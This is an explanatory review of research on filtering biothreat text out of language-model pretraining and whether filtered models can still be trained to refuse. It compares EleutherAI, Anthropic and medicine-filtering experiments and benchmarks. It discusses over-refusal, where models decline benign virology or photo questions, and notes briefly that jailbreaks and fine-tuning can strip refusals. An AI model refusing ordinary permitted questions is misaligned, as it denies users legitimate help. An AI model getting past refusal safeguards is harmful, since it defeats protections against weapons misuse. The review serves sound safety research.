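# Refusal and safety training in language models pretrained without biothreat data

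## Pretraining filters, refusal training and the worry about combining them

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, a small part of which covers things a developer would rather the model couldn't explain, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually address this at the end of training by teaching the model to refuse requests for such material. But users can get round these refusals with specially worded prompts (jailbreaks), and anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can train the refusals away. A pretraining filter instead removes text about the chosen subject from the training data, so that the model never learns the subject.

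Most researchers who work on filtering pretraining data also want models to be trained to refuse, as a second layer of protection. It isn't obvious that the two methods work well together, because a filtered model has to learn to refuse questions about a subject it has hardly read about.

### From raw text to a chat model

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text. They followed this with annealing, also known as midtraining, which is a shorter run with a larger share of high-quality, instructional and specialist text. Their annealing run used 50 billion tokens. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text fluently but has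 no particular habit of answering questions.

In instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model further on example conversations to teach it to answer requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used about 460,000 of them. Refusal training often comes last and can use far fewer examples. It pairs certain requests with refusals, and mixes in ordinary requests with ordinary answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) used 500 refusals and roughly 7,000 ordinary examples.

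That mixing doesn't always work. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) compare asking how to shoot someone with asking where to shoot a good photo. A model that refuses both is over-refusing, probably because it has learned to associate the word "shoot" with refusal. They traced part of this over-refusal to the stock refusal sentence in the training examples. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing over-refused less and stayed about as safe.

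The standard account is that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later stages give it its behaviour. Rathi and Radford hold a version in which pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training brings them out in usable form. This is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Enough fine-tuning can also teach plain facts, which is why O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models with 300 million tokens of biology papers. But the rule works well for a narrow fact about a particular pathogen, since a few thousand chat examples are unlikely to contain it. Annealing also adds knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered that stage too.

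### Two ways to filter

Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject they want to remove and "retain domain" for everything they want to keep. Document-level filtering keeps or discards whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document containing two or more terms from a blocklist. One version of their filter removed every flagged document, while a milder version, used on the annealing data, sent flagged documents to a small classifier for a further check. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

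Documents rarely cover only one topic, though. Rathi and Radford filtered for medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and found that only about half the tokens in the documents they flagged were medical. Just 23% of all the documents in their corpus had no medical tokens.

Token-level filtering targets only the flagged words in a document. If a news story about a hospital strike contains one sentence on drug doses, a token filter can drop that sentence, while a document filter has to keep or drop the whole story. Rathi and Radford tried two variants. Loss masking keeps the flagged tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank placeholder, so they aren't in the context either.

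### The recognition worry

One worry about combining pretraining filters with refusal training is that a model needs to have learned about a hazard to recognise requests about it. Refusal training shows the model a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and the model must generalise from them. It will refuse a new request if its internal representation of that request resembles its representation of the examples, and those representations come mostly from pretraining. A model trained on a wide range of text about viruses has some basis for separating work that enhances a virus from work that treats an infection. Without that text, the model may represent the two in much the same way, since they share most of their vocabulary. It would then either miss harmful requests phrased unlike the examples or refuse requests across the whole field.

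Rathi and Radford set out to test this worry, which they attribute to "Wu, 2021". The citation is to a short blog post by J. Wu (2021), *Filtering vs finetuning*, which is about racist text and doesn't discuss weapons. Wu compares two ways to get an anti-racist model. A developer can filter out racist documents, or keep them, treat pretraining as "learning knowledge", and fine-tune the model to argue back. Wu prefers the second in principle and offers an analogy, which the post calls very imperfect, that someone raising an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter the child from it.

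Wu objects that filtering avoids the question of what the model should do when it gets a racist request anyway, but stops short of claiming that a filtered model would be unable to refuse. Wu also predicts that filtering will work less well as models improve, because better models will infer the intent behind a racist essay prompt even if they saw nothing like it in pretraining. If that's right, it weakens the worry that filtered models won't recognize requests they should refuse. A model that can infer the intent of an unfamiliar request well enough to comply can presumably infer it well enough to decline.

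The worry may also apply less to virology than to racism. Experiments with toxic text later gave it some support, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it applies only to propensities, such as toxicity or eagerness to comply, which don't require precise facts. They expect filtering to work for scientific knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. They present this as speculation, and it is mainly about whether filtering suppresses the unwanted behavior or knowledge. They did not train their own filtered models to refuse.

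The best evidence for the worry within biology comes from Lee and colleagues. They define refusal selectivity as

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Selectivity is 0 when a model refuses hazardous and non-hazardous questions equally often and 1 when it refuses only the hazardous ones. The method puts a special marker before hazardous sentences during extra pretraining, then fine-tunes the model to refuse hazardous questions but answer the same questions when the marker is present. Varying the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100% changed how much hazardous knowledge each model kept. Over 24 runs, selectivity rose with retained knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would be a perfect match in ordering). The proposed explanation is that a model that has learned the answer can base its refusal on that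 answer, while a model with ordinary refusal training can rely only on how the question looks.

This effect is real but moderate, and it may not carry over to filtering. Every run began from a finished chat model that had already been trained on plenty of biology. The low-knowledge runs also trained on wrong answers, and a misinformed model may not behave like one that was never trained on the subject. Knowledge doesn't guarantee precise refusals either, since the over-refusal that Kim and Kim describe occurs in ordinary, unfiltered models.

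### Declining whatever looks unfamiliar

Ignorance could instead make refusal easier. A filtered model doesn't have to understand why a question is hazardous if it can detect that the question is unlike its training data. Rathi and Radford propose this explanation for their results in medicine, where refusal training worked better than the worry would suggest for at least one kind of filter. They argue that distinguishing seen from unseen tokens is much simpler than judging whether a passage is toxic, because a model will already have seen most of the words in a toxic passage in innocent contexts.

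Work on made-up answers lends this some support. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared models that differed only in the fine-tuning labels on questions they had little knowledge of. As new questions got less familiar, the model whose labels were true answers gave wrong answers more often, while the model whose labels were "I don't know" gave that reply more often. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses a similar idea in a training method that adds an "I don't know" token to the end of the target response when a model shows no knowledge of a fact.

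Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) also hints at the mechanism. It describes a circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. Features for well-known entities switch the circuit off, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It presents its cases as proof that a mechanism exists in one model, with no guarantee that it is general.

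The same circuit sometimes misfires. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known" feature can still fire, and the model makes something up. Filtering could easily create the same problem with pathogens. A rule that removes documents with two blocked terms keeps those with just one, so a pathogen's name may remain in news stories and novels after the science has been removed. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is the obvious way the unfamiliarity intuition could fail.

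### Three outcomes that people run together

"The safeguard worked" can mean that the model lacks hazardous knowledge, that it refuses requests for that knowledge, or that it refuses only those requests. Suppose a model is asked what would make a flu virus spread more easily between people, which is a question of a hazardous kind, and why the flu vaccine changes every year, which is benign. Here is how four imaginary models might handle the two questions.

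| Model | Spread question | Vaccine question | Lacks the knowledge? | Refuses? | Refuses only the hazardous one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, no refusal training | Makes something up | Answers | Yes | No | No |
| Filtered, crude refusal training | Refuses | Refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfiltered, crude refusal training | Refuses | Refuses | No | Yes | No |
| Unfiltered, precise refusal training | Refuses | Answers | No | Yes | Yes |

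Real models can also lack hazardous knowledge without refusing hazardous questions. Lee and colleagues asked open-ended questions of a model that had undergone unlearning, which edits a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge. It got 91.2% of the hazardous questions wrong and refused 0.4% of them. A model with ordinary refusal training refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions, but also 48.2% of benign virology questions, for a selectivity of about 0.49. A model trained with their own method refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the benign ones, for a selectivity of about 0.66.

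A single test score can hide whether a model lacks biothreat knowledge or is refusing to answer. WMDP-Bio, the usual benchmark here, is a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology that is fairly harmless in itself and serves as a proxy for real weapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The model with ordinary refusal training scored 1.9% in the multiple-choice version of the experiment, which is too low to be explained by ignorance, because it was declining to pick an answer. A score near 25% doesn't show how a model would respond to an open-ended question. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues measured what their filtered models knew but reported no refusal rates on biothreat requests.

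The distinction also narrows the dispute, because both sides could be right. The recognition worry applies most to whether a model refuses selectively, while the unfamiliarity intuition mostly predicts that it will refuse. A model that declines whatever looks unfamiliar will also decline the vaccine question if the filter removed most text about flu, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately built their filters to err on the side of removing too much.

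### Why bother with refusal if the knowledge is gone?

There is a reasonable case for skipping refusal training when biothreat data has been filtered out of pretraining. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. This seems right as far as facts stored in the weights go.

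But a model that lacks the knowledge and doesn't refuse usually answers anyway, and much of what it says is false. When asked how adults get botulism, one of Rathi and Radford's document-filtered models listed salmonella and *E. coli* among the common causes, while the unfiltered baseline correctly replied that the cause is a toxin from a different bacterium. Another filtered model told its user that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Wrong answers to hazardous questions can still contain usable details. Lee and colleagues had three AI judges look for procedures, quantities, materials and similar detail in replies to such questions. At least one judge found some in 13.8% of the replies from the unlearned model, against 6.9% for their own model, which mostly refused, and 45.0% for the original. The unlearned model had learned the biology before losing it, so a model that never learned it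 may leak less.

Users can also supply the missing text themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biothreat questions when the prompt included a paper abstract containing the answer. Filtering can't prevent this, but a model trained to refuse might still decline the request. A developer whose refusals held up in such cases would still need a filter mainly for models whose weights it releases. EleutherAI notes that users can fine-tune refusals away, and it is much harder to put back knowledge that was never there.

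Refusals are also more predictable than the faulty replies filtered models can give. Rathi and Radford want developers to keep control of a model's behaviour in the filtered field. Without that control, their filtered models gave some replies that had nothing to do with the question, some that were fluent but wrong, and one, about bone cysts, that got stuck repeating the word "bacteria". A developer can test for a refusal before release and count how often it appears, which is hard to do with replies that go wrong in a different way each time.

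## The 2025 biothreat filtering experiments and what they measured

In August 2025 two groups published experiments in which they pretrained language models from scratch without text about weapons. One group came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and EleutherAI, which builds and releases open language models. The other was at Anthropic. Both groups found that their filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on questions about hazardous science and about as well on nearly everything else. Neither group tried to teach a filtered model to refuse, so the results measure what the models knew and give very little evidence of how they would behave.

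### Making the blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues began with a labelled collection that accompanies the WMDP-Bio test, containing 24,453 papers on biothreat proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology. They gave 15,231 of the proxy papers, one at a time, to the language model Llama 3.3 70B and asked it to list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term indicated biological risk by itself. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

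A random sample of the resulting terms includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "bioinformatics", "memory b cells" and "taq dna polymerase", a standard laboratory enzyme. The two-term rule flagged 8.42% of the documents in the pretraining data and 9.36% of those in the annealing data, which contains more science.

The blocklist caught 98% of the proxy material in labelled test documents. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were proxy material, was 58% on a test set made from the labelled collections and 44% after the researchers added ordinary web documents. They didn't measure precision on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

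The second stage of the filter is a classifier, a small model called ModernBERT-Large fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, which are very unlike most web text, so the researchers had another language model rewrite many of them as lectures, magazine-style articles and exams. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the whole document. The researchers chose this very low threshold to remove about 5% of the annealing data.

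The names of the two main filters, "strong" and "weak", are slightly misleading, because both use the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. They differ only during annealing, when the strong filter still uses the blocklist alone and removes 9.36% of documents, while the weak filter adds the classifier and removes 4.96%. In the weak version, the researchers replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

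Even the weak filter removed plenty of harmless text, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. It also removed a popular article about the world's deadliest viruses. If a model refuses unfamiliar requests, removing everyday writing like this from its training data could make it refuse harmless questions about outbreaks too.

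### Models that differ only in their data

Filtering made the datasets smaller, so the filtered models went through theirs slightly more than once to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. All other settings were identical, so a difference in scores between two of these models should come from the data.

The annealing data was half web text, roughly 20% instruction-like material and 30% academic papers and encyclopedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than a comparable recipe would, because they could not have measured the filter's effect if the unfiltered baseline knew no virology. They trained the baseline until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation for a model.

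These models are weak, even for their size and date. On the harder version of the test, the unfiltered baseline scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular open model of similar size, scored 65%. The experiment therefore shows what filtering does to a model that would otherwise have learned a modest amount of proxy biology.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way and called the remaining 868 the "robust" set.

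On the robust set, the unfiltered baseline scored 43.20%, the strong-filter model 34.68% and the weak-filter model 33.87%. Elsewhere the paper gives 42.97%, 35.37% and 33.99% for the same models, but the discrepancies are too small to matter. With 868 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the two filtered models are effectively tied. Both still score clearly above the 25% expected from guessing.

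In a second test, which the researchers call a cloze test, the model sees the question without the answer options. The researchers calculate how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation, correcting for length, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Of the questions, 1,076 suit this format. The baseline scored 36.34%, the strong-filter model 24.44% and the weak-filter model 26.77%, so both filtered models were at chance.

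It's not obvious why the filtered models beat chance on one test and not the other. They may retain some relevant biology that shows only when they can compare the options, or the robust set may still contain questions that a model can answer by elimination. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards the second kind of explanation when they discuss a similar gap under one of their attacks. The cloze test is also less able to detect leftover knowledge, since even the baseline scored only 11 points above chance.

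A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed quizzes and exam papers, leaving it with less practice at the format. The researchers checked this by training the baseline and the weak-filter model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after screening them with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points. This is fairly good evidence that the filtered model lacked the knowledge being tested.

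The researchers also trained a model with a much narrower "extra weak" filter, which used the classifier at both stages and raised its threshold to 0.5. It removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed, and 2.02% of annealing documents. EleutherAI's model card lists the model's robust score as 38.02%, against 42.97% for the baseline and 35.37% for the strong filter. The extra weak filter therefore had about two thirds of the strong filter's effect on this score while discarding a small fraction as much text. If a model needs to have read ordinary virology to refuse selectively, this model would be a better starting point than one trained with either of the main filters, but nobody seems to have used it that way.

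Filtering did little harm to the models' general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the baseline scored 44.92%, the strong-filter model 43.21% and the weak-filter model 44.82%. The average scores across MMLU and three tests of language and common sense were 56.05%, 55.53% and 57.88%, in the same order. The weak-filter model's higher average does not show that filtering improves general ability.

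Almost all of the gain comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on this test fell by 16 points between the end of pretraining and the end of annealing, so LAMBADA is an unstable measure here.

To check that the filtered models retained knowledge of harmless biology, the researchers used high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for their purposes, but it means the paper has no separate score for ordinary virology, the field where over-refusal would be most likely to appear.

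Fine-tuning only partly restored the missing knowledge. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat proxy papers, the filtered models still scored noticeably below the baseline model, while a model protected only by circuit breaking returned to baseline levels after a small amount of the same training.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Chen and colleagues filtered for a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They tried six ways of detecting harmful documents. The method that took the least compute matched text against a list of worrying names. Another compared how well two models, one of them specialised in weapons text, predicted a document, on the theory that the specialist would do much better on harmful material. The two most accurate methods were "constitutional" classifiers, which rely on a written description of what counts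 as harmful. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, with that description in its prompt. The other was a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The post compares the methods by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful documents caught and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. The prompted Sonnet classifier scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned one 0.94. The post's text gives no scores for the other methods.

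These scores come from synthetic documents because the team had no labelled ones. For harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For harmful examples, a version of the same model without the usual refusals answered questions from WMDP, the wider test that includes WMDP-Bio.

Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small classifier for the full scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Despite its promising F1 score, the two-step filter did not reduce the model's CBRN score, which rose slightly. Adding the list of names to the small classifier made no consistent difference either, so the team used the small classifier alone.

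Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a prompt. Both explanations seem plausible. The slight rise in the score is probably noise, but the failure to reduce it is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a filter's accuracy on synthetic examples is a poor guide to how well it will work. The EleutherAI experiments support this. Their blocklist had an F1 score of only 0.61 to 0.73 on its own test documents, mostly because of false alarms, yet filtering with it still removed much of the knowledge that the benchmark measures. To keep a model from learning this material, catching nearly all the harmful documents may matter more than classifying each document correctly.

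For the main experiment, the Anthropic team pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. They describe the models as "medium" in size without giving a number and don't report what share of documents the filter removed.

At the chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Performance did not drop significantly on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering reduced performance most on harmless chemistry and biology.

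### Putting the results on one scale

Anthropic's headline figure is a 33% reduction, which sounds much larger than a fall of 2.9 points. The difference comes from adjusting for guessing. Only the part of a score above 25% can reflect knowledge:

reduction = (unfiltered score − filtered score) ÷ (unfiltered score − 25)

For Anthropic's models this is (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25), or 2.9 ÷ 8.7, which is about 33%. The same formula works for the EleutherAI models.

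| Models | Questions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP, CBRN | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | 43.20% | 34.68% | 47% |
| Same, weak filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | 43.20% | 33.87% | 51% |
| Same, strong filter | WMDP-Bio, all | 52.79% | 39.91% | 46% |
| Same, weak filter | WMDP-Bio, all | 52.79% | 41.16% | 42% |
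| Same, strong filter | WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 105% |
| Same, weak filter | WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 26.77% | 84% |

The reduction of 105% just means that the filtered model did slightly worse than guessing.

In the table, the weak filter's reduction ranges from 42% to 84% depending on which questions are included, and which of the two filters has the larger reduction changes between the robust set and the full test. Comparing 33% with 47% or 51% is therefore not enough to conclude that the EleutherAI filters worked about one and a half times as well.

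The formula also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge scores 25%, which is false for a test with questions it can guess from the wording of the options. Filtering out weapons text won't remove this ability. The EleutherAI team excluded many such questions from its robust set, but the Anthropic post doesn't mention doing so. Anthropic's figure also combines results for several kinds of weapon, with no separate result for biology.

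Anthropic's baseline was only 8.7 points above chance, so small errors in either score have a large effect on the ratio. If the stated uncertainties are independent standard errors, the 33% has an error of five or six points. The sampling error for the robust-set figures is closer to ten points. Anthropic chose a filtering threshold that did not measurably reduce harmless abilities, while the EleutherAI team accepted many false positives to avoid missing biothreat data.

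Both filters removed a substantial part of the measured knowledge, but neither removed all of it on multiple-choice questions.

### Why a low score leaves refusal open

O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning because their tests needed only single answers to single questions. The resulting models aren't usable as assistants. EleutherAI warns in the model card that they often repeat themselves and don't follow users' instructions, and suggests further training as valuable future work. Counting refusals from such a model would be pointless because it doesn't consistently answer requests.

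None of the 18 released models was trained to refuse hazardous requests. Ten had no further training aimed at safety. Six have circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text but doesn't teach it to refuse. The last two were trained on deliberately false biology, which the researchers hoped would reduce their knowledge further. Instead, this often raised scores on the proxy tests, perhaps because biology-like text made the models better at guessing. The only refusals the paper grades are in an appendix and come from models whose training data another group had filtered for toxic text.

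Anthropic's post reports only capabilities, measured by accuracy on multiple-choice questions and by how well the models predict prose and code. It describes no chat training and gives no examples of how a filtered model responds to a request for help with a weapon.

In their later work on filtering, Rathi and Radford argue that with dual-use information, developers mostly care about the capabilities a model exposes to its users, whereas filtering acts on the model's underlying capabilities. They still consider filtering safer for now because the available safeguards applied after pretraining are so easy to break.

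A multiple-choice score doesn't measure whether a model would refuse to answer. In one common method, the researcher looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the four options and takes the highest as its answer. The model never writes a reply, so it can't refuse. A model that would decline every one of these questions in conversation could still get a high score. The cloze test also uses probabilities instead of a written reply.

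In the other method, the model writes its answer and a refusal counts as wrong, so ignorance and refusal both lower the score. The ordinary chat model that Lee and colleagues started from scored 79.2% on WMDP-Bio. If it were trained to refuse a random 68% of the questions and answer the rest as before, it would score 0.32 × 79.2%, or about 25%, the same as a model that had never read any virology.

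The model trained with the paper's own method scored 17.9% on the multiple-choice hazardous questions, and the model that had undergone unlearning scored 22.9%. Despite these similar scores, the first model refused most of the questions when the answer options were removed, while the second refused almost none.

Even a score far below 25% isn't reliable evidence of refusal. Lee and colleagues applied another unlearning method to a different model, Phi-4, which then scored 18.7% on WMDP-Bio. It also averaged 16.8% on ordinary academic questions, so the method had probably damaged the model's general abilities.

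A score near 25% also does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. The unfiltered EleutherAI model with circuit breaking scored 29.49% on the robust set, lower than either of the main filtered models, although its training data included everything that the filters removed. The difference between it and the filtered models became clear only when the researchers fine-tuned them and the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its performance.

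None of this seriously weakens the two studies' findings about knowledge. The filtered models had no reported refusal training, so refusals probably don't explain their low scores. The check with multiple-choice practice makes unfamiliarity with the format an unlikely explanation too. But the scores don't show how a model would behave after safety training. A model that scores 33.87% might learn to refuse only hazardous requests, or it might learn to refuse every question about viruses.

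### Later versions and newer refusal tests

O'Brien and colleagues published a revised version of their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The filters and scores are the same, and the models still have no instruction tuning. The main addition is another fine-tuning attack, which uses 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed and the classifier had rated most likely to be hazardous. Fine-tuning on these documents restored less of the missing knowledge than fine-tuning on the WMDP papers did. Chen and colleagues likewise named fine-tuning and information in the prompt as next for study, and didn't mention refusal.

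As of December 2026, there seems to be no published refusal rate on biothreat requests for either group's filtered models. In the closest experiments, Lee and colleagues measured refusals in biology, but on models with ordinary pretraining, and Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse requests about medicine rather than biothreats.

Researchers now have better ways to measure biology refusals directly. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse. Each concerns a biological agent classed as high-risk under published rules and gives no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic reason for the request. Its developers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, for 1,425 calls in all. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 107 evaluations and uses paired tasks to assess performance and refusal together. Its developers restrict access to the full set for biosecurity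 reasons.

Tests like these would need some adjustment for filtered models. The scoring program in *RefusalBench* looks for strong refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply. It also counts empty replies and replies blocked by the company hosting the model as refusals. That is sensible for comparing commercial products, but an empty reply from a filtered model might be a sign of confusion, and the model would get credit for a refusal it never learned. The 15 prompts also can't measure selectivity without benign questions for comparison.

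The missing experiment wouldn't be especially hard to run. The EleutherAI models are public, so a researcher could give the unfiltered baseline and a filtered model the same instruction tuning and refusal training, then compare how often they refuse hazardous and benign questions about viruses. The difficulty is that refusal training has to include examples of biothreat requests, which puts back a little of the vocabulary that the filter removed. A few hundred short refusals would restore very few facts, but they might make the names of some pathogens familiar again, which could lead the model to answer when it should decline.

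## Refusal training on models that never learned medicine

Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse, which neither 2025 biothreat group did, but they filtered out medicine instead of biothreats. They pretrained models without medical text, taught them to refuse medical questions, and counted how often the models refused new ones. They chose medicine because models small enough to pretrain many times learn a fair amount about symptoms and drugs, but too little about weapons for anyone to measure what a filter removed. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which a good filter should leave alone.

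Refusal training worked better than on an unfiltered model when the filter removed individual medical words, but it worked badly when the filter removed whole documents, at least in the main version of the experiment. Both biothreat groups removed whole documents, so it matters why the two filters gave different results.

### Taking medicine out

The pretraining data was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The definition of "medical" covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology, immunology and virology. It did not cover public health, epidemiology, psychology, pregnancy or childcare, so text on those topics stayed in the data.

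A token filter needs a label for every token, and no such labels existed. Rathi and Radford created them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule extends the label to whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89, and the classifier for whole documents scored 0.94.

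The two token-level methods, loss masking and removal, treat flagged words differently. Suppose the classifier flags "penicillin for the infection" in the sentence "The nurse gave him penicillin for the infection, and he went home". Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict the flagged words, but it still reads them when it predicts "and he went home", so it may still learn something about what they mean. Under removal, it reads placeholders instead, so it gets almost no training on the medical words even as input. Rathi and Radford expected masking to keep the surrounding text coherent, but thought it might let the model build useful representations of the flagged words.

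The document filter removed the 18% of documents that its classifier labeled medical, but a lot of medical text remained. According to the token classifier, 37% of all documents were more than 10% medical, so at least 19% of documents met that threshold and passed the filter.

Models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, whichever filter was used. Their written answers differed more. Asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model attributed it to bacteria, but the wrong ones. The loss-masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the removal model described botulism as the formation of a larger cell. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the token-filtered models' answers correct a tenth to a twentieth as often as the baseline's.

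### The refusal experiment

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the chat-trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on two datasets. The models learned to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, and to reply normally to Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Rathi and Radford used Claude to remove the medical questions from Alpaca. They chose Alpaca because its phrasing is close to HealthSearchQA's, so a model couldn't succeed by refusing anything that looked like a short question.

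They then gave each model unseen questions from both sets, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal. A model that had learned the intended rule would refuse all of HealthSearchQA and none of Alpaca. They ran the refusal training with three random seeds. In a second version, the models learned to refuse by writing one special token instead of a sentence.

| Model | Medical questions, refusal sentence | Alpaca, refusal sentence | Refusal token version |
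|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice the baseline's refusal rate | No notable rise | Refuses medical questions well above the baseline's rate |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | Refuses almost nothing | Level with the baseline |
| Document filtering | Refuses only slightly more often than on Alpaca | Refuses nearly as often as on medical questions | Slightly behind the baseline, with few Alpaca refusals |

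The removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the baseline, contrary to the worry that filtering makes refusal training less effective. The baseline therefore refused at most half of the medical questions, which is poor for a model that knows plenty of medicine and only has to learn to refuse anything medical.

The refusal training was probably light. Rathi and Radford reused their chat-training settings without tuning them for refusal. The experiment therefore measures how readily refusals spread to new questions, but not how much further they would spread with more training. With more examples, the baseline might also refuse nearly all medical questions, and removing medical data would then add little. The evidence that removal makes refusal easier to train is stronger than the evidence that it makes a fully trained model refuse more.

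The three seeds varied only the refusal training, so a quirk in one model's pretraining would affect all three of its runs. The removal model's advantage appeared with both kinds of refusal, while the document-filtered model's heavy refusal of Alpaca appeared with only one. The evidence in favor of removal is therefore stronger than the evidence against document filtering.

### Refusing what looks untrained

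Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusal training on a filtered subject requires the model to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. A removal model has had almost no training on a word like "thrombus". A crude rule of refusing such unfamiliar inputs would then cover most new medical questions without the model understanding any of them.

The comparison between the removal model and the loss-masked model is probably the best evidence for the trained-versus-untrained account, better than the tests that Rathi and Radford designed for the purpose. Neither model learned the answers to medical questions, but the loss-masked model refused no more often than the unfiltered baseline. It differs from the removal model mainly in that its pretraining text still contained the medical words. This result counts against the rival explanation that the removal model refuses because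 it has no good answer, which would leave refusal training with less of a tendency to answer to override.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that masked material stays familiar. It describes chess models trained on text that included replies to check, but with no training signal on those replies, which is loss masking under another name. A masked model with 64 million weights learned which replies were good without learning that it had to reply. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. Yet when two or more replies were legal, the legal reply it rated highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

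Their models of molecular formulas behaved similarly. A model that was never trained to close rings gave the correct closing symbol a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the training signal for closing rings was restored, the probability was 0.36.

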